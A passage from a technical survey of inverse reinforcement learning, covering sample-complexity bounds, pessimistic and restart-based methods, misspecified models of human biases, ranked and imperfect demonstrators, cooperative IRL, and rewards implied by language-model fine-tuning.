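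The second formula is the reward that a cloned policy already supplies, so a soft-optimal learner repeats the 80/20 split on the longer road. Similarly, when the researchers reversed the effect of every arrow in a simulated grid, so that "left" moved right, the new policies largely repeated the expert's original actions and travelled in the opposite direction.

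## How much data and computation the inverse problem needs

A real learner has a limited number of demonstrations and usually has to learn by trial where its actions lead. Whether this makes IRL harder than ordinary reinforcement learning depends on what counts as a solution. Finding one reward that fits takes no data, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every expert optimal. Theorists therefore ask for the whole feasible set, a reliable test of any proposed reward, or, if the reward has a known form, its weights as far as behaviour determines them.

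### Estimating the whole feasible set

Metelli and colleagues count an estimated set as accurate to within $\epsilon$ if every reward in the true set is within $\epsilon$ of some reward in the estimate, and vice versa. Two rewards are within $\epsilon$ of each other if they never differ by more than that, whatever the state, action and step. All rewards lie between −1 and 1. The learner knows the expert's policy and can query any action in any state at any step, which shows it one random next state. On some problems, any method that fails with probability at most $\delta$ then needs, on average, a number of queries of at least the order of

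$$\frac{H^3SA}{\epsilon^2}\Big(S + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\Big)$$

Here $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $H$ is the horizon. If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, $H^3$ becomes $H^2$.

Querying every action in every state equally often achieves this rate up to constants and logarithms, but the constants are large. With 100 states, 5 actions, a horizon of 20, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the lower bound is about 9 million queries, while the guarantee for equal sampling requires trillions.

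The extra factor of $S$ arises because the learner must allow for every possible reward. When the reward is known, a learner can judge an action by one number, the expected value of the next state. The feasible set contains rewards that value the next states in many different ways, so an error in any transition probability matters for some of those rewards. In the hard problems that Metelli and colleagues construct, each action leads to about $S$ next states with nearly equal probability, slightly higher for half of them and slightly lower for the rest. The number of possible patterns grows exponentially with $S$, and the learner has to work out the pattern for every action.

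By comparison, finding a good policy for one known reward takes on the order of $H^3SA\log(1/\delta)/\epsilon^2$ episodes. In reward-free exploration, the learner explores first and must then be able to plan for any reward it is given. Lazzati and colleagues proved that this takes on the order of $H^3SA(S+\log(1/\delta))/\epsilon^2$ episodes, the same expression as for the feasible set. The feasible-set result isn't strictly comparable with the other two, because it is stated in single queries and errors in the reward, while they are stated in episodes and errors in the return. But in both settings, not knowing the reward in advance adds $S$ to the $\log(1/\delta)$ term. With 100 states and 95% confidence, this addition multiplies the amount of data by about 34, ignoring constants.

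### Learning from recordings

In *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024) reached a more favourable answer for learners that have only recordings. The recordings may come from any policy, as long as an expert has labelled each state with the action the expert would take. Ordinary demonstrations qualify because they already contain the expert's actions.

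The method uses the explicit formula for the feasible set, which turns any value function $V$ and penalties $A$ into a reward. It estimates the transition probabilities and the expert's actions from the recordings, puts them into the formula, and subtracts an amount that is larger where the data are sparser. With high probability, the estimated reward $\hat r$ does not exceed anywhere the reward $r$ that the exact formula gives for the same $V$ and $A$.

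This pessimism protects a learner that later optimises the estimate. Let $\pi$ be optimal for $r$ and $\hat\pi$ for $\hat r$, and suppose the two rewards give $\pi$ nearly the same return, within $\epsilon$. Then

$$J_r(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; J_{\hat r}(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; J_{\hat r}(\pi) \;\ge\; J_r(\pi) - \epsilon$$

The first step holds because $\hat r$ is never higher than the true reward, and the second because $\hat\pi$ is optimal for $\hat r$. Without pessimism, the first step could fail, and the learner could exploit an overestimated reward.

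The recordings need to cover only the policy on which the reward must be accurate. The method needs at most on the order of $H^4S^2C/\epsilon^2$ episodes, ignoring logarithms, where the coverage constant $C$ here averages the ratio of visits over states and steps instead of taking the worst case. This is similar to ordinary offline reinforcement learning, except for an extra factor of up to $S$ from handling every $V$ at once. Zhao and colleagues conclude that IRL is not much harder than ordinary reinforcement learning in this setting.

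Their guarantee is weaker than it may sound if the only recordings are the expert's own. If all ten recorded trips take the road, the estimate is accurate for the road, but the method subtracts the largest possible amount from the reward for the field because no recorded trip crosses it. A learner that plans with this reward will normally stay on the road. This is safe imitation, but it doesn't show how bad the field is. The ambiguity also remains, because someone still has to choose $V$ and $A$.

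Zhao and colleagues also give an online version, which first explores without a reward and then applies the same method. It needs on the order of $H^4S^2A/\epsilon^2$ episodes, but the theorem applies only when the error $\epsilon$ is extremely small. With 100 states, 5 actions and a horizon of 10, $\epsilon$ would have to be below $10^{-25}$.

### One odd choice among a million

These bounds all grow with the number of states. In ordinary reinforcement learning, assuming a linear MDP with $d$ features removes that dependence. Lazzati and colleagues prove that even under this assumption, estimating the feasible set can require at least one query to the expert for every state.

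The proof needs only one decision and one feature. Suppose a walker starts at a random one of a million gates and takes either the road or the field. The feature is 1 for the road and 0 for the field, so the reward is $\theta$ for the road at every gate and 0 for the field. If the walker always takes the road, any $\theta$ from 0 to 1 fits. If the walker takes the field at a single gate, that gate rules out a positive $\theta$ and the others rule out a negative one, so only 0 fits. A learner that hasn't checked every gate can't tell which of these sets is correct. The forward problem here would be trivial with a known reward.

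The difficulty disappears if the learner already knows the expert's policy. Exploration then takes on the order of $H^5d(d+\log(1/\delta))/\epsilon^2$ episodes, however many states there are. Lazzati and colleagues also found that it helps to assume the expert's chosen actions have similar features in neighbouring states, because a learner can then infer the expert's choice in one state from its choices in nearby states. Assuming only that each action has similar features in neighbouring states isn't enough.

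*Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) extends the impossibility result to wider classes of function approximation and to experts who may fall short of optimal by up to a known amount $U$. For such experts, however, the two sets in the gate example differ by only about $U/S$. With a million gates, a learner that only needs an accuracy of 0.001 could ignore the difference. The problem therefore comes mainly from requiring exact optimality, which lets one choice in a million rule out almost every reward.

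### Scoring rewards instead of listing them

Lazzati and colleagues replace the yes-or-no condition with a score, the amount by which the expert falls short of the best possible return under a proposed reward:

$$\mathcal{C}(r) = J^*(r) - J^{\pi_E}(r)$$

A score of 0 means the reward is feasible, and higher scores mean a worse fit. In the gate example, $\theta = 1$ has a score of one millionth if a walker takes the field at one gate. Min-max IRL minimises this same score, apart from the bonus for randomness.

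In their example, an expert can choose a muffin, a cake or a bad vegetable soup, with true rewards of 1, 0.99 and −1, and always chooses the muffin. A reward that puts the cake 0.01 ahead of the muffin has a score of 0.01. A reward of 1 for the soup and −1 for the other two has a score of 2. The feasible set excludes both rewards, although only the second is badly wrong.

A reward can score well despite errors that the behaviour doesn't reveal. A reward of 0.99 for the muffin, 1 for the soup and −1 for the cake also scores 0.01, despite being wrong about both alternatives. The score also depends on scale. Dividing the soup-loving reward by 1,000 lowers its score from 2 to 0.002, and a reward of zero always gets a perfect score. A low score is therefore a reason not to reject a reward, but not evidence that the reward is correct.

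The algorithm that estimates these scores, CATY-IRL, has four steps:

1. The learner explores the environment with a reward-free exploration method, without using the demonstrations.
2. When someone proposes a reward, the learner estimates the expert's return from the demonstrations. For a linear reward, this is the average feature totals multiplied by the weights.
3. It uses the exploration data to plan for the proposed reward, which gives an estimate of the best possible return.
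4. It subtracts the expert's return from the best return and accepts the reward if the difference is at most a chosen threshold.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, every estimated score is within $\epsilon$ of the true one. If the threshold is $\epsilon$, the learner then accepts every feasible reward and no reward with a true score above $2\epsilon$. The table shows how much data is enough, omitting constants and most logarithms.

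| Setting | Demonstrations | Exploration episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Few states | $H^3SA\log(1/\delta)/\epsilon^2$ | $H^3SA(S+\log(1/\delta))/\epsilon^2$ |
| Linear MDP | $H^3d\log(1/\delta)/\epsilon^2$ | $H^5d(d+\log(1/\delta))/\epsilon^2$ |

In a linear MDP, neither number depends on how many states there are. When there are few states, no method can improve on the worst-case exploration rate by more than logarithmic factors. If the learner knows in advance that it will test only a few rewards, the separate $S$ term disappears, and exploration takes about as much data as ordinary reinforcement learning, where the learner finds a good policy for a known reward. Being ready to test any reward is as hard as reward-free exploration.

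The 2025 paper adds an offline version for small state spaces. Recordings with gaps don't determine the best possible return, so this version uses more cautious definitions of the score. Lazzati and colleagues have no offline method for linear MDPs yet and did not test CATY-IRL in experiments.

### Estimating a few weights quickly

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour estimate a single reward rather than the whole feasible set, and they assume more about the expert. The reward is linear in $d$ known features, the learner knows the transition probabilities, and it models the expert as soft-optimal. They prove that, with $n$ demonstrations, the squared error of the inferred weights and the excess Kullback–Leibler divergence both shrink in proportion to $1/n$. The excess divergence measures how much worse the learner's distribution over episodes fits the expert's than the best distribution the reward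 class allows. Earlier bounds shrank only in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.

The walker who takes the road 80% of the time shows where the rate comes from. After 100 trips, the estimated share is typically off by 0.04, so the estimate of its log-odds, $w_2 - 2w_1$, is off by about $0.04/(0.8\times0.2) = 0.25$. The theorem weights the squared error by the curvature of the loss, which measures how strongly behaviour responds to the reward. Here the curvature is $0.8\times0.2 = 0.16$, so the weighted squared error is $0.16\times0.25^2 = 0.01$, which equals $1/n$.

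With $d$ weights and deterministic transitions, the corresponding number is $\beta d/n$ if the expert is soft-optimal for a reward in the class. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that no estimator can improve on this order. Random transitions can make min-max IRL less efficient. In the frozen-pond example, where only the penalty for falling in is unknown, the number is about $2.1/n$ instead of $1/n$.

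The theorem requires positive curvature in every direction, meaning that any change in the weights changes the behaviour. The walker's two weights, taken separately, do not meet this condition, so the result applies only to the combination $w_2 - 2w_1$. The theorem also requires a minimum number of demonstrations. This number is high if the expert is nearly deterministic, because small changes in the weights then hardly change the behaviour.

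This fast rate is consistent with the impossibility result for linear MDPs. At $\theta = 0$, an optimal walker is indifferent and may choose differently at each of the million gates, so the learner has to check them all. A soft-optimal walker takes the road with the same probability at every gate, and that probability depends only on $\theta$, so a trip from any gate is evidence about all of them, and one odd choice means very little. The rate is also consistent with Metelli and colleagues' bound, which measures how much data is needed to learn transition probabilities that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour assume the learner already knows.

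### Restarting from the expert's states

A learner can have enough demonstrations and still need an impractical amount of practice, because each forward problem in the inner loop may involve a long search. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates this with a branching tree in which the expert always turns left. While the reward is still changing, it may mistakenly assign a value of 1 to another endpoint as well as the expert's. Standard IRL then makes the learner search the whole tree for the highest reward, and a tree with 20 successive two-way choices has about a million endpoints. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) prove that in the worst case the number of interactions grows like $A^H$, where $A$ is the number of actions available at each step and $H$ is the number of steps.

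Most of this search is unnecessary. The learner only needs a policy that does as well as the expert under each temporary reward, not the best policy for each, and the demonstrations show which states the expert passes through. Suppose a simulator can place the learner at the expert's last decision. The learner tries both actions there and keeps the better one. It then starts one decision earlier and tries both actions again, following the choice it has already made for the last decision. Working back through the tree this way takes 40 trials instead of a million.

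Swamy and colleagues turn this idea into two algorithms. One works backwards as in the example and produces a separate policy for each step. The other trains a single policy by starting from a random point in a demonstration, taking a random action and then following the current policy to the end. For both, the number of interactions per round grows only polynomially with the horizon.

However, errors can compound again because the learner practises from states that the expert reached. In the worst case, the loss grows with the square of the horizon, as it can for cloning. The learner still has an advantage over a clone, because it can learn through practice which mistakes matter. Suppose the expert walks along the middle of three lanes and only the bottom lane is bad. If the learner's policy for the second step sometimes slips down a lane, the learner can find through practice that moving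 up at the first step makes the slip harmless, whereas a clone would stay in the middle because the expert did.

A third method, FILTER, mixes restarts from the expert's states with ordinary starts. Swamy and colleagues tested it on mazes and on simulated walking robots, with 25 demonstrations for each robot task. Cloning already matched the expert on the robot tasks with that much data, so they made these tasks harder by replacing some of the learner's actions with random ones. FILTER learned faster than an improved version of GAIL and did better than cloning in four of the five environments. An equal mix of starts worked best for the walking robots, while always restarting from the expert's states worked best in the mazes, where exploration is harder.

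Restarting requires a simulator that can be set to any state, since a real robot can't begin halfway through a backflip. *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (2024) describes an alternative that uses ordinary starts. The learner keeps the expert's transitions in its replay memory, much as DQfD does with a known reward, and uses the expert's actual next action when it computes value targets for those transitions. This sped up learning considerably on standard simulated robots, but the method has less theoretical support than restarting, and the paper leaves stronger foundations to future work.

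The learner may also be unable to do what the expert does, for example because its body or sensors are different. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, point out that practising from the expert's states may then be a waste of time. A humanoid robot might learn to finish a backflip from the halfway point without ever being able to get there. They prove that restarts still avoid quadratic growth in the loss if, whatever the reward, the learner's policies can come close enough to the best available improvements in the expert's states. The learner can meet this condition without being able to copy the expert.

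In this setting too, the number of demonstrations need not be the main obstacle. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues give a method that chooses, from a finite set of policies, one whose occupancy measure is close to the expert's. The number of demonstrations it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies. But the method requires known transitions, and their theorem doesn't bound the computation needed to compare the policies.

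They propose restarting the learner from a wider range of states. Ideally, this range would cover the states visited by the best policy the learner can carry out, but that policy is what the learner is trying to find. Recordings of the learner's own earlier attempts, even poor ones, are a reasonable substitute because they contain states it can reach. The learner uses these recordings only as starting points and still infers the reward from the expert's demonstrations. In simulated control and locomotion tasks with several kinds of mismatch between learner and expert, the extra starting points improved performance when they covered the learner's best achievable behaviour better than the demonstrations did.

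## Demonstrators who err or who know they are teaching

Every guarantee for an inferred reward assumes that the learner has a correct model of how the expert turns preferences into actions, for instance by always choosing the best action or by choosing better actions more often, but people often do neither. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. A learner that attributes this to a weakness for short-term rewards might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night. More likely the student misjudged how long the work would take, but the learner can't determine that from the student's actions alone.

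### Separating preferences from mistakes

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) turn this difficulty into a general argument. They describe a person by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which maps rewards to policies and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. Even unlimited observation reveals only the policy $\pi = p(R)$.

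If nothing is assumed about the planner, any reward can explain any behaviour, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always returns the observed policy $\pi$. A robot that makes no assumptions about the planner can't do much to limit its losses either. Suppose it must choose between two actions whose rewards lie anywhere between −1 and 1. The wrong choice can earn 2 less than the right one. Tossing a coin limits the worst expected loss to 1, and no policy does better. In general, for every policy there is some reward under which its loss is at least half the largest possible.

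An obvious remedy is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. Applying the planner to the reward gives the policy, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself. Three explanations come close to that limit:

| Planner | Reward | What it implies about a walker who takes the road |
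|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and follows $\pi$ | 0 everywhere | The walker has no preferences |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action $\pi$ takes, 0 for others | The walker wants to do exactly this |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action $\pi$ takes, 0 for others | The walker wants to do anything else |

Each of these explanations adds only a few lines of code to the policy. The true explanation is probably longer, because it has to include the exact size of every bias, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts the price someone will pay for chocolate or wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this claim as a conjecture and support it with evidence that people's judgements of rationality vary between cultures, and even within one person.

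Preferring simple explanations fails even without the conjecture. If the sign of the true reward is reversed and the planner pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives, the two reversals cancel. The behaviour is the same, and the program is hardly any longer. A rational walker who loses 1 per step and 3.39 per unit of mud takes the road, because its return of −3 is better than the field's −4.39. An anti-rational walker who gains those amounts and always picks the lowest return also takes the road, because 3 is lower than 4.39. If the field dries out, both walkers cross it. Observing the expert in several environments can resolve much of the ambiguity that shaping causes, but it doesn't help here. The ambiguity matters because a robot that inferred the second walker's reward and maximised it would seek out mud.

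### Adding assumptions or evidence

People routinely judge each other's aims and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions they didn't learn from behaviour alone, and call these normative assumptions. IRL already relies on one, that the expert is nearly optimal. This rules out the anti-rational walker, but not the walker who wants to do exactly what they do, since that walker is perfectly rational. Ruling out that walker takes a further assumption about the reward, for instance that it depends only on steps and mud.

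Evidence other than behaviour can also help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a full house at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have decided from his confidence that he holds the one hand that beats hers. For this hand the two rewards are exact opposites. An observer who could see whether Alice calculated the odds or assessed Bob would know which reward she had. However, the observer must already know what each part of her reasoning represents, which is much harder with a brain than with a labelled computer program.

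### Learning the demonstrator's biases

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and that either the person is close to optimal or the learner knows the true reward in some tasks.

Their planner was a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers imitate the steps of value iteration. It takes a map and a reward and returns action probabilities. When the rewards are known, the learner can train the network to reproduce a person's choices. The learner can then hold the network fixed and estimate an unknown reward by adjusting the estimate until the network's output matches the person's behaviour.

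The tests used 14 by 14 grids and 8,000 policies from each simulated demonstrator. One demonstrator was optimal. Of the other five, two overvalued immediate rewards (only one of them anticipated its own temptation), one planned only a few steps ahead, one was overconfident about where a move would take it, and one was underconfident. Each of the six also had a noisy version. One learner received the rewards for 7,000 of the tasks. Another received none, so it first trained the network to imitate a simulated optimal planner and then adjusted the network and the rewards together.

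The table shows how much of the maximum true reward an optimal planner earned with the inferred reward, averaged over the six demonstrators in each column.

| Planner used for inference | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network, assuming an optimal person | 87% | 47% |
| Network, assuming a noisily optimal person | 75% | 85% |
| Network, learned with some known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network, learned without known rewards | 87% | 86% |
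| Exact planner, assuming a nearly optimal person | 96% | 48% |

Learning the planner did at least about as well as the better fixed assumption in each column, so it protected against choosing the wrong one. But when there was no noise, the exact planner did better than any network, even though it ignored the biases that five of the six demonstrators had. Shah and colleagues conclude that the network's imprecise planning hurts performance more than learning the biases helps. With noise, the results favour learning, although the comparison has no exact planner designed for noisy demonstrators.

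The learner without known rewards had to assume that the demonstrator was near-optimal. When it didn't start from an optimal planner, it earned between −4% and 3% of the maximum reward, roughly as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

A bias can even make behaviour more informative if the learner understands it. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with two possible goals near a hole. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever goal is worth more, so the learner can't tell which one they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the better goal.

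### Which wrong models still work

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that no model of human behaviour will be free of error, except perhaps in very narrow domains. For example, most IRL methods assume that people discount future rewards at a constant rate, but many people prefer \$110 in 31 days to \$100 in 30 days and then, a month later, prefer \$100 today to \$110 tomorrow. It is therefore important to know which errors in the model still allow a usable reward to be inferred.

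An earlier paper, Skalse and Abate's *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), answered this for unlimited data and the three standard models. It counted the inferred reward as a success if it had the same optimal policies as the true reward or, under a stricter standard, if it ranked all policies in the same order.

| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
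|---|---|---|
| Optimal expert | None | None |
| Action-based (Ramachandran and Amir) | Any, if the expert takes the best actions most often | Wrong $\beta$ only |
| Maximum-entropy | Wrong $\beta$, and others with no simple description | Wrong $\beta$ only |

A wrong $\beta$ is harmless because it only rescales the inferred reward, which doesn't change how the reward ranks policies.

The action-based model tolerates many other errors if the goal is only to find the best policy. Suppose a walker takes the better route, the road, 60% of the time, however much better it is. With $\beta = 1$, the learner infers a difference of $\ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$ between the routes instead of the true 1.39, but it still ranks the road higher. The model fails if a worse action is the most common one. If the field path forks into five equally muddy tracks, a maximum-entropy walker enters the field 56% of the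 time, because five tracks with weight 1 each outweigh one road with weight 4. An action-based learner would then rank the field higher.

### Small errors with large effects

None of the standard models tolerates an error in the discount or the transition probabilities if the inferred reward must have exactly the same optimal policies as the true one. That left open whether a small error in the model might cause only a small error in the reward. Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a small error in the model can cause a large error in the reward. They remove shaping from two rewards, scale them to the same size, and measure the distance between them. The distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies alike, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 for most unrelated pairs. No bound below 0.5 on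 the distance between the inferred and true rewards can be guaranteed, however small the error in the discount or the transitions.

Suppose a walker can go straight home for a reward of 0, or take a two-step detour with a reward of 1 for the first step and 0 for the second. The walker's discount is 0.89, but the learner assumes 0.9. Rewards of −179 and 200 for the two steps of the detour then fit the walker's choice of the detour perfectly, because $-179 + 0.9 \times 200 = 1$. With the correct discount, the same rewards give the detour a return of −1, so the inferred reward favours going straight home. A robot that also plans with 0.9 will still take the detour, so the mistake shows only when someone uses the reward with the correct discount.

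Transition probabilities cause the same problem when the reward can depend on the next state. For example, the reward might be 995 when the ice on the pond holds and −1,005 when it breaks. A learner who thinks the ice holds half the time would calculate an average reward of −5, but if it really holds 51% of the time, the average is 15.

These examples need enormous rewards. If every reward in the detour example is between -10 and 10, the wrong discount changes the comparison by at most 0.1, which matters only when the two routes are nearly tied. The theorems describe the worst case over all reward functions. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the rewards could avoid some of the failures, provided the permitted set still includes the true reward.

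They also prove that small errors in the observed behaviour can be just as damaging by their measure. With $\beta = 1$ and a weight of 1 on steps, walkers with weights of 2.01 and 1.99 on mud behave almost identically. But they prefer opposite routes, so the distance between their rewards is 1. Choosing the wrong route lowers either walker's reward by only 0.01 per trip. The measure doesn't reflect how small this loss is because it rescales the rewards before comparing them.

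### Learning from ranked demonstrations

A learner that treats a poor demonstrator as nearly optimal will usually learn to perform poorly too. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, avoided this by asking for a ranking of the demonstrations. Their method, T-REX, trains a neural reward $r_\theta(s)$ to give better demonstrations higher totals. Whenever demonstration $\tau_j$ ranks above $\tau_i$, it minimises

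$$-\log \frac{\exp \sum_{s\in\tau_j} r_\theta(s)}{\exp \sum_{s\in\tau_i} r_\theta(s) + \exp \sum_{s\in\tau_j} r_\theta(s)}$$

This is ordinary classification, so the reward can be inferred without practice in the environment or a record of the demonstrator's actions. A reward of zero no longer fits, because it would give every demonstration the same score even though some are better than others. Reinforcement learning then optimises the inferred reward.

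Suppose a walker makes three bad trips, the first with 6 steps and 3 units of mud, the second with 5 and 2, and the third with 4 and 1, and ranks each above the one before. Each trip has one less step and one less unit of mud than the last, so the ranking implies that $w_1 + w_2 > 0$, where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the penalties for a step and a unit of mud. Every linear reward that fits the ranking therefore gives the road, with 3 steps and no mud, a higher value than all three trips. But the ranking doesn't show whether to cross a dry field, because steps and mud always changed together. Weights of −1 and 2 fit the ranking, but a learner with those weights would take the longer road even when the field is dry.

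Brown and colleagues collected demonstrations from a PPO agent at successive points in its training on three simulated robots. They ranked these by true return and used only the lowest-ranked ones for T-REX, such as the worst 9, 12 or 24 for HalfCheetah. They trained five networks on 5,000 pairs of 50-step excerpts and averaged the outputs to get a reward, then trained a new policy on this reward plus a standard penalty for effort. On HalfCheetah and Hopper, the new policy did better than the demonstrations at every quality level tested. Across the robot tasks and Atari games, policies trained with T-REX often scored more than twice as much as the best demonstration.

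The robots' task was to move forwards as fast as possible. This suits this kind of extrapolation because doing more of whatever made one run faster than another usually helped. The rankings for the robots also came from the true reward. Human rankings would contain mistakes, although T-REX still performed well when Brown and colleagues added substantial errors to the rankings.

### Combining several imperfect demonstrators

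Rankings don't help if two demonstrators are equally good at different things. The May 2026 paper *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* instead uses a limit $\epsilon_k$ on how far each demonstrator $k$ falls short of the best possible return. It keeps every reward that satisfies

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) - J_r(\pi_k) \le \epsilon_k \quad \text{for every demonstrator } k$$

Each new demonstrator can only shrink the set.

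Let $D = w_2 - 2w_1$ be the advantage of the road over the field, with a true value of 1.39. One walker takes the road 80% of the time and is at most 0.28 worse than optimal. If the road is better, this walker loses $0.2D$, so $D \le 1.4$. If the field is better, the walker loses $0.8|D|$, so $D \ge -0.35$. A second walker takes the road 95% of the time and is at most 0.07 worse than optimal, which raises the lower limit to about −0.07. The behaviour of these two suboptimal walkers therefore rules out any reward that makes the field much better than the road.

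The paper proves that the set becomes accurate if some mixture of the demonstrators is close to optimal and their limits are tight. The set can also become accurate even if no demonstrator is near optimal, provided they are varied enough that every seriously wrong reward would put at least one of them below their declared standard. In constructed examples, maximum-entropy and ranking methods keep a fixed error, while the new method's error can be made arbitrarily small. The paper also reports that the new method does better than these methods in a grid world and in fine-tuning a language model.

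The guarantees depend on the declared limits being correct. If someone claimed that the first walker was within 0.1 of optimal, the method would conclude that $D \le 0.5$ and exclude the true reward. Limits that are too loose are safer but less informative. The learner also needs another rule for choosing among the remaining rewards, as it does with a single optimal expert.

### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

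All these methods treat the demonstrator as someone doing a task, perhaps badly. But a person who knows a robot is watching may act differently in order to teach it. Someone showing a robot how to make coffee might open a cupboard to point out the spare supplies, even though this slows the task down.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models reward learning as a game between a human and a robot. At each step, both see the state, act and receive the same reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$. Only the human knows the parameter $\theta$, which describes what the human wants. The robot starts with a probability distribution over its possible values. The robot's goal is to maximise the human's reward, so it should learn, for example, that the human wants coffee without coming to want coffee itself. Because they share the reward, the human has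 a reason to teach the robot about $\theta$, and the robot has a reason to learn.

Games in which each player has private information are usually extremely hard to solve. Here the only private information is $\theta$, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues can reduce the game to a decision problem for a single planner with one hidden variable. This problem is simpler, but it can still be hard to solve. They prove that at least one optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's beliefs about $\theta$.

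In the main example, the human first makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$. Suppose the robot initially considers every $\theta$ from 0 to 1 equally likely.

| Value of $\theta$ | Human's best action alone | Human's best action as a teacher | Robot's response to the teacher |
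|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.446 | 2 staples | 2 staples | 90 staples |
| 0.446 to 0.5 | 2 staples | 1 of each | 50 of each |
| 0.5 to 0.554 | 2 paperclips | 1 of each | 50 of each |
| Above 0.554 | 2 paperclips | 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips |

If $\theta = 0.48$, a human who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.04. The robot infers a preference for staples and makes 90, worth 46.8, for a total of 47.84. If the human instead makes one paperclip and one staple, together worth 1, the robot makes 50 of each, for a total of 51. The human's output is worth 0.04 less, but the robot's is worth 3.2 more. The two totals are equal at the boundary, $\theta \approx 0.446$, where $92(1-\theta) = 51$.

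The teaching works here even if the robot expects ordinary expert behaviour. The robot then wrongly infers from one of each that $\theta$ is exactly 0.5, but it still makes 50 of each. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulated navigation task with two areas of high reward. An expert acting alone went straight to the best spot, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. When teaching, the expert visited both areas, which gave the robot a better estimate of the reward.

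The teacher in that task chose its path knowing how the robot would interpret it. A robot can be badly misled if it is wrong about whether a demonstrator is teaching. If a walker takes the road once and the field once to show a robot where they lead, a robot that assumes soft-optimal behaviour infers that the walker is indifferent between them. The opposite mistake can be just as serious. If a human with $\theta = 0.48$ makes two staples without thinking about the robot, a robot that assumes it is being taught concludes that $\theta$ must be below 0.446. It then gives the true value a probability of 0, which no later evidence can raise.

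*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out that people may find it easier to perform a complicated task well than to teach it optimally, because a teacher also has to think about how the robot learns. A robot that can't tell whether a person is performing the task or teaching it would do better to assign some probability to each.

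## Language models: fine-tuning on demonstrations and learning rewards from them

Generating text is a decision process in which the state is the prompt plus the text so far and each action appends the next token. The episode ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit.

The transitions in this process are deterministic and known, so a learner can practise on any prompt without a simulator and can restart from any point in an expert's answer. The states also form a tree, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. A model that writes a wrong token therefore can't return to the expert's exact text, although it may write a correction later.

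Supervised fine-tuning is behaviour cloning on prompts paired with expert answers. The expert may be a person or a stronger model, as *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) explains. Foster, Block and Misra's analysis of the log loss applies, so cloning need not fail when answers are long. However, their analysis assumes that the learner minimises the loss exactly. Training a neural network doesn't guarantee this, and Zeng and colleagues know of no study of how the resulting errors affect performance.

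### The reward that fine-tuning implies

Like any cloned policy, a fine-tuned model supplies the reward $\log\pi(a \mid s)$. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation: Recovering Dense Rewards from Demonstrations*, work this out for individual tokens, starting from IQ-Learn. They treat the scores that the model assigns to possible next tokens as soft action values $Q$. Without a penalty on the reward, IQ-Learn's objective for one expert answer is

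$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\big[Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_{t+1})\big] - V(s_0) = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\log\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The left side is the total implied reward minus the value of the prompt. It equals the fine-tuning objective because $\log\pi = Q - V$ and the final value is 0, so the intermediate values cancel. A fine-tuned model therefore already contains a reward for every token.

But the demonstrations don't determine how an answer's total reward is divided among its tokens. Suppose a two-token answer has token probabilities of 0.5 and 0.04, whose logs give rewards of −0.69 and −3.22. We could set the first token's reward to 0 and subtract 0.69 from the reward of every token that could follow it. Each complete answer would keep the same total, so the same policy would still be soft-optimal. This is potential shaping, and in a tree it can move reward freely along a text. Using each token's log-probability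 as its reward is convenient, but many other divisions fit the expert's behaviour equally well.

A more basic limitation is that a learner that optimises $\log\pi$ with the usual entropy bonus gets the fine-tuned model back. To produce a different model, the method has to change the reward or how the learner optimises it.

### Training on the implied reward

Li and colleagues change the reward by subtracting the log-probability under an earlier checkpoint, saved halfway through fine-tuning:

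$$\hat r(s,a) = \log\pi_{\text{tuned}}(a \mid s) - \log\pi_{\text{half}}(a \mid s)$$

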